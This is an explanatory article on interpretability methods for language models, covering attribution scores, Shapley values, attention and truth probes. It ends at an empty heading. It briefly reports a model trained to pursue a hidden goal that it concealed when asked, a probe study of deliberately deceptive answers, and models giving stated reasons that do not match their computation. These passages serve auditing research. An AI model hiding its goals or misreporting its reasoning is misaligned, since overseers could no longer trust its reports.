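# Explaining why large language models produce their outputs, and testing whether their internal signals mean anything

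## What would it mean to explain a language model's output?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeatedly picking one of these pieces, adding it to the text and running the network again. Research that tries to explain the results is called interpretability or explainability, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. The methods differ mainly in what researchers examine, which may be the input text, the numbers the network computes along the way, the operations that link those numbers, or what the model writes when asked for a reason.

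A very small task shows the differences. Suppose a model continues the text "Review: The film was not good. Sentiment:" with "negative". Why did it produce that word?

### From the prompt to the label

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they process text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Here the tokens are roughly "The", "film", "was", "not", "good", and so on. The model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a long list of numbers. At this stage the embedding of "good" is not affected by the "not" before it.

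The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head at position *i* compares the vector there with the vectors at the same and earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix to the stream:

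$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j* and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that the head learned in training. Because $j \le i$, no information can flow backwards from "good" to "not" in the film review, so the model can only combine the two words at "good" or a later token. The layer's second addition comes from a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which detects patterns in the vector at each position separately and adds a learned response for each pattern it finds. The model's activations at a given layer and position are the vectors of numbers computed there.

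After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, $W_U$, to get a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For example, if "negative" has a logit 2 higher than "positive" and every other token scores far lower, the odds are $e^2$ to 1, which gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The software then draws a token from that distribution. Since about one run in eight would print "positive" from the same activations, an explanation of the output is, strictly, an explanation of the logits.

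Because every component only adds to the residual stream, the logits split into a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum \text{attention outputs} + \sum \text{feed-forward outputs}\Big)\, W_U .$$

Anyone with the weights can therefore work out how much each head and each block directly added to the difference between the scores for "negative" and "positive". A complete record of this arithmetic is accurate, but it doesn't give someone who asks "why this word?" the few facts that made the difference, in terms a person can follow, or show what would have changed the result.

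A language model's output is hard to explain partly because of the model's size. A modern model has hundreds of billions of parameters, which would cover entire cities if printed on paper, according to Jeffrey in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. The bigger difficulty is that nobody wrote down the procedure or what each parameter is for. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies from data, and that developers can't readily understand them. Examining single neurons is of limited help because most have several unrelated functions, according to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). A large term in the sum may also originate in an earlier part of the model, as when a late head that raises "negative" is only passing on what an early layer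 worked out.

### Four explanations of one label

Here are four answers that a researcher might give about the film review.

- The words that mattered: the label came from "not" and "good", and without "not" the model outputs "positive".
- What the activations contained: by the middle layers, the activations at "good" and after it represented a negative opinion.
- The computation that linked them: attention heads carried information about "not" to the position of "good", later components turned the pair into a negative opinion, and others moved that opinion to the final position, where it raised the logit of "negative".
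- The model's own stated reason: asked why, the model writes that "not" reverses the positive word "good".

All four can be true of the same run, because they describe different parts of one causal chain and a later text about it. Something close to such a chain exists in small models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied two early model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and found a single direction in activation space with positive text at one end and negative text at the other. In 27 examples with negation, the value along this direction at the negated word (such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it") usually flipped between the first and tenth layers of the smallest GPT-2. On template film reviews, they also traced nine attention heads that together pick up the opinion words, write a summary at the word "movie", and use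 both the opinion words and the summary to produce the verdict. They did not identify which components cause the flip, though they suspected the feed-forward blocks.

Each of the four can also sound right and still be false. For the words, suppose the model had merely learned that short reviews with "not" in them tend to be negative. Deleting "not" would still change the label, and a display that highlighted "not" and "good" would look sensible. We would need another input, such as "The film was not bad", to show that the model was not using "not" to reverse the meaning of the next word. The look of the display is poor evidence either way. In the experiments in *LLMs Explain't* (2026), maps of attention weights kept their linguistic structure even under perturbation.

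Reading activations can mislead because a model can hold information it does not act on. Information is encoded if a researcher can recover it from the activations, and used if changing it changes the output in the expected way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and compares it to human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. The model does use the sentiment direction. When Tigges and colleagues erased it, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on a standard set of one-sentence film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from erasing the direction at commas alone, which readers would be unlikely to highlight as important.

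Other readings do much worse. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, that detects whether a statement is true. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and instructed it to answer deceptively. They broke its activations into features (directions that each, ideally, stand for one concept) and ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False output was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On held-out data, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the evidence is stronger for the ordering than for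 the size of the gap. These results cover one probe at one layer of one model.

Negation is an in-between case. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and checked which of two candidate answers got the higher logit. The models were right 92% to 97% of the time without the negation and only 45% to 58% of the time with it. Yet adding the negation shifted the logits in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, and by the fourth layer a simple classifier could recover "not" almost perfectly from the activations at the negated phrase. A model could therefore represent the negation and still answer "bird", because attention heads in later layers that promote familiar associations (flying things, birds) outweighed the negation's effect. Cutting off late attention to most of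 the prompt raised Llama-3.1's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8% at the best layer, which the researchers chose after trying them all.

An explanation can describe a computation that would produce the model's output but that the model did not use. For example, a model could get from "not good" to "negative" in at least two ways. It might push down words related to "good" and leave the rest unchanged (suppression), or it might build a representation of "not good" that promotes words like "bad" (construction). Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in the two models they dissected, with construction visible in over 80% of examples and suppression in over 30%, based on another language model's judgement of which tokens were related to the phrase. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, describe a different mix for questions like "What is not the capital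 of Spain?", with weaker retrieval of "Madrid" and a push towards a favoured alternative such as "Paris". The prompts and most of the models differ, so both accounts may be right about what they measured. Neither group traced a sentiment label, so applying either account to the film review would be a guess. Switching off a head and seeing the label change would not settle the question, since, as Hu and colleagues stress, that shows that the head matters but not what it does.

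Then there is the model's own reason. The model writes it after the label, in further runs of the network, and nothing forces those runs to consult the computation that produced the label. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got there, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's suggested cause is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such hints. By the same reasoning, a model would probably write that "not" reverses "good" whether its label came from a reversal or from the mere presence of "not". (Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, raises a related doubt.)

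### Faithful and plausible

The standard terms for this gap come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it correctly describes what produced the output. They give the example of a system with a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that supplies reasons for the system's decisions. The generator is trained to sound like a person with a good reason, and nothing in that training requires its text to match how the system made the decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes the same criticism of large language models in general, whose training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Conversely, an explanation such as "Activity at the full stop raised the logit of 'negative'" could be perfectly faithful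 but would convince almost nobody.

The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one hardly matters for a film review. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the system's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) looks at healthcare and autonomous driving for similar reasons, and cites the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's data protection law. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for developers: fixing the root causes of bad behaviour, detecting faulty mechanisms behind acceptable-looking outputs, and predicting problems before they arise. Yoon and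 colleagues give an example of the first. In two recent commercial models, correct answers changed under negation in only 48% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60% for Claude Sonnet 5. On open models, the group used its diagnosis to design a training method that reduced such failures. An audit before release is a harder test, since a model may not disclose what the auditor is looking for. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which the model tended not to reveal when asked, and its researchers found features related to that goal in the model's activations.

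### One output or a general behaviour

"The label came from 'not' and 'good'" is a claim about one sentence. "The model reverses the sentiment of whatever 'not' applies to" is a claim about indefinitely many, including "not bad" and "not only good but moving". Researchers call explanations of a single output local and explanations of the model's behaviour at large global, or general. Atakishiyev and colleagues define the local kind as a simple function *g* that imitates the model *f* in a neighbourhood $N_x$ of the input *x*, which one finds by minimising

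$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f, g; N_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g).$$

The first term penalises disagreement with the model, the second penalises complexity, and λ sets their relative weight. The result depends heavily on the choice of neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood contains only versions of the review with words deleted, the rule "negative whenever 'not' appears" may fit every one of them, but it may fail if "The film was not bad" is added.

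Detailed accounts of computation are usually local as well. Lindsey and colleagues draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another on a single prompt. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the model. The graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas" includes a "Texas" step. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates on the prompt studied but not whether it operates elsewhere.

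General claims need evidence across many inputs, and they tend to hold only partially. Yoon and colleagues averaged the change that negation makes to the activations at the end of the prompt. The changes in individual examples pointed in much the same direction as this average (their mean cosine similarity to it was 0.85, where 1 is identical). Subtracting the average restored the un-negated answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The examples evidently share a negation signal, but it accounts for under half of the answers, even though the researchers had excluded every case where the model got the negation wrong.

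### The missing answer key

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates two kinds of ground truth: the features that determine the correct label, and the features that influenced the model's prediction, however misguided. In the film review, any reader knows that "not good" is negative because of "not", but an explanation that points to "not" is faithful only if that word influenced the model's prediction. If the model relied on a spurious cue instead, a faithful explanation has to report that cue.

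For models trained on ordinary text, that second key is generally unavailable. It is also missing for the features that researchers extract from activations. According to *DECODE* (2026), a typical extraction yields between 16,384 and 262,144 features, none with a known true description, and different automatic explainers often give contradictory descriptions of the same feature. Researchers instead use proxies, such as whether deleting the words an explanation highlights changes the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each proxy rests on its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness, so results vary across tasks and models.

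A proxy can also give a high score when there is nothing to find. In *LLMs Explain't*, a method for inferring which properties a model represents scored highly even on random or corrupted features. This is a reason to run every method on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question, and to ask whether the evidence makes an explanation identifiable, that is, singles it out from its rivals. Another remedy is to test methods on models built to follow a known rule. *Pando* (2026) uses models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree, so researchers can check exactly whether examining a model's internals helps them predict what it will do, beyond what they could learn by questioning it. The limitation is that someone chose the rule in advance, whereas whatever rule turned "The film was not good" into "negative" came out of training and may be nothing like a decision tree.

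## Which parts of the input led to the output?

An input attribution method gives each word, sentence or document in the prompt a score for its effect on the output. The result is a claim such as "the label came from 'not' and 'good'". The scores explain a single number, usually the logit or probability of one label, or the log-probability of a whole response (the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens).

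### Deleting words

The most direct method is to delete a word, run the model again and record how far the number falls. Researchers call this leave-one-out attribution, or occlusion. For a passage $c_i$ in a context $C$, with a question $X$ and a response $Y$, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score as

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X).$$

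A positive score means the passage made the response more likely. Here is the same calculation for the words of "The film was not good", with plain probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple. All the numbers are invented.

| Text the model sees | Probability of "negative" | Score of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| The film was not good | 0.90 | |
| film was not good | 0.90 | The: 0.00 |
| The was not good | 0.89 | film: 0.01 |
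| The film not good | 0.88 | was: 0.02 |
| The film was good | 0.05 | not: 0.85 |
| The film was not | 0.70 | good: 0.20 |

Going by these scores, "good" looks like a mildly negative word. Now delete both "not" and "good", and suppose that "The film was" gets 0.50. From there, adding "good" alone lowers the probability by 0.45, and adding "not" alone raises it by 0.20. If the two effects simply added up, the full sentence would get 0.25. It gets 0.90, and the missing 0.65 is the interaction between the two words:

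$$0.90 - 0.70 - 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.65.$$

No list of single-word scores can show this, because the 0.65 comes from the two words together. Deletion can similarly miss the effect of repeated information. If two passages in a prompt state the same fact, removing either one alone may not change the output, in which case both score zero.

Researchers can also replace a word instead of deleting it. The sentence then stays grammatical, but the score depends on the replacement, since swapping "not" for "very" and swapping it for "never" ask different questions. (Editing whole concepts in a question is also a way to test a model's stated reasons.)

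### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ words and $\nu(T)$ the model's output when it sees only the words in $T$. The Shapley value of word $i$, in the form that Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give, is

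$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\big[\nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T)\big].$$

Equivalently, the Shapley value of word $i$ is the average change in the output when word $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words. If "The film was" is held fixed, only "not" and "good" are added, so there are two orders. Adding "good" changes the probability by −0.45 if it comes first and by +0.20 if it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is −0.125. Adding "not" changes the probability by +0.20 if it comes first and by +0.85 if it comes after "good", so its Shapley value is 0.525. The two values add up to 0.40, exactly the difference in probability between "The film was" and the full sentence, whereas the deletion scores for the same two words add up to 1.05.

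"Good" now has a score of −0.125, although deletion gave it a positive score. Both scores are calculated correctly, but the negative one doesn't mean that the model would be surer the review is negative without "good". Deleting the word lowers the probability that the review is negative from 0.90 to 0.70.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes too many model runs for long inputs. The formula needs the model's output on all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ words, which means 32 runs for five words, about a million for 20 and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Thies and colleagues computed values exhaustively only for problems with up to 25 inputs. In practice, researchers sample some of the subsets and estimate the rest. Another common approach is to fit a simple function to the samples. *SelfCite* (2025) describes one such method, ContextCite, which deletes random sets of sentences, measures how likely the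 original response remains, and fits a linear function to the results. The function's few non-zero weights serve as the scores. A linear function has no term for the combination "not good", so it still leaves out the interaction between the two words.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradients can score every word at once. A gradient measures how fast the output $F$ changes as each number in a word's embedding changes, and software computes it with the same backward pass that training uses. Input × gradient multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and the sum of the products is the word's score. This score estimates how much $F$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming $F$ kept changing at its current rate.

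The estimate fails if the true curve bends. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a word's embedding grows from zero to half its usual size, then stays at 1. At full size the slope is zero, so the word scores zero, even though shrinking its embedding to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this. The method averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, such as all-zero embeddings, to the real input $x$:

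$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example the slope is 2 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the score is 1. The scores also satisfy a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This holds because the terms inside the integrals add up to the rate at which $F$ changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. In practice, software replaces each integral with a sum over a few steps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) used 16. The choice of baseline matters more than the number of steps, because the scores explain only the difference between the input and that baseline.

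### The dispute over attention

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The model computes these weights on every run, and for each position $i$ a head's weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one, so they can be read as shares of importance. Jain and Wallace argued against this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), a study of models older than today's transformers. They found that the weights often disagreed with gradient scores, and that quite different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that weights constructed after the fact, detached from the rest of the trained model, prove little about the weights the model learned, and that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

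In a transformer, attention weights can be a misleading guide to which tokens affected the output. For each token $j$, a head at position $i$ adds $a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$ to the residual stream, so a large weight $a_{ij}$ has almost no effect if $W_{OV}$ shrinks $x_j$ to almost nothing. By the later layers, $x_j$ also contains information from earlier tokens, so a head that attends to "good" may be copying information that came from "not".

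### Testing a highlight

The scores for a sentence usually end up as a highlight on a few words. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests of such a highlight in 2020. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the model's label on the full text and $r$ is the set of highlighted words, the definitions, which *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) also uses, are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

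Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's original output falls when the highlighted words are removed, and it should be large if the explanation is good. Sufficiency is how much that probability falls when only the highlighted words are kept, and it should be small.

In the invented example, one possible highlight is "not good". Removing it leaves "The film was", which scores 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. If "not good" by itself scores 0.86, sufficiency is 0.04. Another possible highlight is "not" alone. Removing it leaves "The film was good", which scores 0.05, so comprehensiveness is 0.85. If "not" by itself scores 0.60, sufficiency is 0.30. "Not" alone does better on comprehensiveness because removing it turns the review into praise, while removing both words leaves the model with nothing to judge. The pair does better on sufficiency.

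*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that, with longer texts, removing the highlighted sentences had a limited effect whichever method was used to choose them. It attributes this to models' ability to write plausible text from memory. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that the wrong sentences were highlighted or that the model didn't need the text.

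### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to deletion scores, Shapley values and both of the tests above is that removing words can produce text unlike what the model learned from, such as "The film not good". If the label then changes, the cause may be the odd input rather than the missing word.

One response is to alter the input less severely. Zhao and Shan (2024) zeroed the embeddings of words at random, using each word's attribution score as its chance of being kept (or, for comprehensiveness, of being zeroed). Huang and Chan found that a method that gives high scores keeps more words, and so does better on the sufficiency test whether or not its scores are any good. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the original sufficiency measure (rescaled so that higher is better). Six established methods kept between 8 and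 21 words and got at most 0.089.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. With this correction, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the input. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need a lot of context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

The corrected tests are also relevant to the dispute over attention. Across five datasets, attention weights from the last layer beat random scores on sufficiency (0.493 against 0.427 on one model, 0.461 against 0.365 on the other), about as well as gradient methods did. On comprehensiveness, they did about the same as random scores (0.768 against 0.779, and 0.507 against 0.499). Raw attention seems to carry some information about which words are enough to produce the output, but little about which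 words the output depends on. Huang and Chan acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings is still unnatural.

A second approach is to fill the gaps with natural words. Zhao and Shan's attribution method, ReAGent, does this by using another language model to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. In Huang and Chan's comparison, ReAGent did worse than both attention and the gradient methods on average sufficiency, though they ran it with reduced settings to save computing time.

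*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes changing the model instead. Its definition of a valid masking test requires the model to have seen masked text during training. Training on masked text solves the problem for new models but doesn't help with models trained without it.

The objection matters little when someone wants to know the effect of removal itself. For example, a developer deciding which search results to drop from a prompt needs to know what the model does without them, and a prompt with one fewer document is still ordinary text.

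### Random weights and an impossibility result

Two older results limit what anyone can conclude from a convincing display. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and recomputed their saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. Some of the maps barely changed, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites the result as an example of explanations that stay visually plausible after the model has lost everything it learned. A map that looks the same either way can't be describing what the model learned. The equivalent for text would be a method that highlights "not" and "good" in any model at all. Passing the test is only a minimum, since a method can respond to the weights and still misdescribe their effect. (Comparing a trained model with a random one is one use of a null model.)

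The other result is a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that, for broad classes of model, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. It applies to methods that are complete and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores), such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. For example, if a model has a single input, completeness fixes that input's score at $F(x) - F(x')$, whatever the function does between those points. Two functions with the same values at $x'$ and $x$ therefore get the same score, even if one is rising at $x$ and the other is falling, so that a small increase in the input would raise one output and lower the other. This can happen, but the theorems don't show that it happens with every model. The researchers recommend choosing a specific question and querying the model repeatedly to answer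 it.

### Long prompts and reasoning

Modern prompts can contain whole documents, and deletion needs one run per word. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, found a shortcut. They give each token a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (suppressed) and expand the output as a power series in the dial settings. Backpropagation gives the first-order terms exactly, and random projections estimate the higher ones. The number of model evaluations needed to get every deletion score to within an error of about ε grows as

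$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon},$$

which does not depend on the length of the prompt. For an error of 0.01 that is roughly 215, times an unspecified constant, and each evaluation costs more than an ordinary run. The guarantee requires "stability", which means that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Liaw and colleagues found a decay consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The results are still deletion scores, so they are no better at detecting repetition or interactions.

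Another option is to cut the text into overlapping windows. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), this reduced the time for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens from 1,230 to 690 seconds but lowered a faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only two forward runs and one backward pass. The method runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen words masked, keeping the response fixed, and then traces the difference in the response's log-probability back to the words. It uses the slope of the line joining the two runs instead of the slope at one point. Each step passes on the whole difference, so the final scores add up to it. Words that supported the response get positive scores, and words that opposed it get negative scores. When two quantities change together, the method splits their joint effect equally between them,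 so the scores don't show the interaction.

The team tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning examples with the model Qwen3-8B, deleting words in order of importance and measuring how much of the response's score remained (lower is better). DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On a set of mathematics problems it scored 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace, an earlier method. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that asked the model to look up several keys at once, scoring 0.352 against DeltaTrace's 0.429 on the hardest, but worse on the three that asked for several values of one key. A test that removes words suits DeltaTrace, because it is designed to explain the effect of masking them. In a more independent test, which measured how much evidence each method could find after the testers had planted it in a long text, DeltaTrace recovered between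 6 and 24 percentage points more than FlashTrace.

When a model reasons before answering, deleting part of the prompt may not show how much the answer depended on it. Suppose the prompt contains a price, the model copies it into its reasoning, and the answer relies on the copy. If a method deletes the price from the prompt but leaves the reasoning in place, the answer may hardly change. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by also tracing influence through the generated text. On two models with 8 billion parameters, adding this step to five existing methods improved the result in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

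### Interactions between words

The interaction of 0.65 in the film review took four runs to compute. Checking every group of up to $d$ words in a text of $n$ words takes on the order of $n^d$ calculations, which long limited such methods to about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) raised this to about 1,000. Its example is the review "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-word methods score "never" and "fails" as positive, although only the pair is positive. The method assumes that only a few groups matter, and chooses which words to mask using a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes, so that those groups can be worked out from the results.

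Explanations are judged by how well they predict the model's output on 10,000 random maskings of the input. SPEX did up to 20% better than single-word methods on long inputs. Random masks remove a large share of the words, so the objection about unnatural text applies in full to the two question-answering datasets, where the model was a Llama model. The objection is weaker for the film reviews, because the model there was DistilBERT, which was trained on masked text.

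SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a 100-word input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched its accuracy with about a tenth as many by using decision trees. When a group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too, and decision trees learn that pattern well from few examples. The method does worse where interactions don't follow the pattern. The researchers also report that Shapley-based scores predicted outputs on these datasets less well than always guessing the average. That comparison is a little unfair, since a Shapley value is an average over contexts and isn't fitted to predict outputs. Thies and colleagues have since used trees to estimate Shapley interactions for groups of words, with lower error than earlier estimators across 54 datasets. Most of those tests measure how close the estimates are to the exact values, so they don't show whether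 the values are faithful to the model.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to explain a mistake. They told GPT-4o mini about a runaway trolley heading *away* from five people and asked whether it was true or false that "You should not pull the lever." The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley scores attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found four words that together pushed the model towards the wrong answer: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the classic puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. Replacing "trolley" with a vehicle not associated with the puzzle would test this directly.

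## What can a trained classifier read from a model's activations?

Attribution scores link the words of a prompt to the output, but they don't show what the model computed in between. To find out whether the model represented a particular property, such as whether a statement is false or a word is a verb, researchers train a probe, or small classifier, to predict that property from the model's activations. This training doesn't change the model.

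### Building a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for internal signals of truth in four open-weight models. Their simplest experiment used 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran the model on each statement and recorded the residual stream at the full stop, because attention can bring information from every earlier token to that position. At each layer, they trained a probe on 1,116 of the statements and tested it on the other 478.

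Their probe is a logistic regression. If $h$ is the activation for a statement and $\mu$ is the average activation over the training statements, the probe's probability that the statement is true is

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each number in the activation (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), and training adjusts these weights so that the correct labels get high probabilities. For example, if $w \cdot (h - \mu)$ is 2, the probability is 88%. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and a $w$ that separates true from false statements is called a truth direction.

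A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract one class average from the other:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}.$$

Difference of means and logistic regression can give quite different directions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 2 higher for true statements than for false ones, but it also rises with the length of the sentence. The second rises with length by the same amount but doesn't depend on truth. If true and false statements have the same average length, the difference of means is (2, 0), and a long false statement can score higher than a short true one. Logistic regression learns to subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of length and separates the classes perfectly. It classifies better, but half of its weight is on a number that doesn't depend on truth.

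Poulis and colleagues score their probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and one that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

### Control tasks

A high score shows that a classifier can recover the label from the activations. It could usually recover the label from the text too, since activations can't contain more information about a label than the text they came from (*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, 2020). A powerful enough classifier could identify the words from the activations and then work out the label from the words. The score would then reflect what the classifier had learned, and the model might not have computed the label at all.

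*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb.

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and use that tag wherever the word appears. "Film" might become an adverb in every sentence.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags.
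3. Test it on new sentences. The tags follow no rule, so the probe can do well only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In an invented example, two probes classify each word as a noun or a verb. "Film" is a noun in "the film" and a verb in "they film".

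| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 60% | 33 points |
| Large network | 95% | 92% | 3 points |

The large network is more accurate, but it also gets 92% on labels that have nothing to do with grammar, so it can evidently memorise a label for almost any word. Many English words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs, so memorising could account for most of its 95%. The linear probe memorises much less, so its 93% is better evidence that the activations themselves separate nouns from verbs. The large network may have picked up the same distinction, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that we can't tell when selectivity is low.

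On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the network's selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points and its accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the linear probe was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may do better just because it makes individual words easier to identify.

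*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the random labelling in control tasks is nothing like language, since "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity and another test gave opposite results for its method, which prompts the model for the label instead of attaching a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on the random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe itself.

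Random word labels also test for only one shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a different one to rule out. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels that they had shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average gap in AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so position can't be the whole explanation. (Probes on randomly initialised networks provide yet another comparison.)

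### Description length

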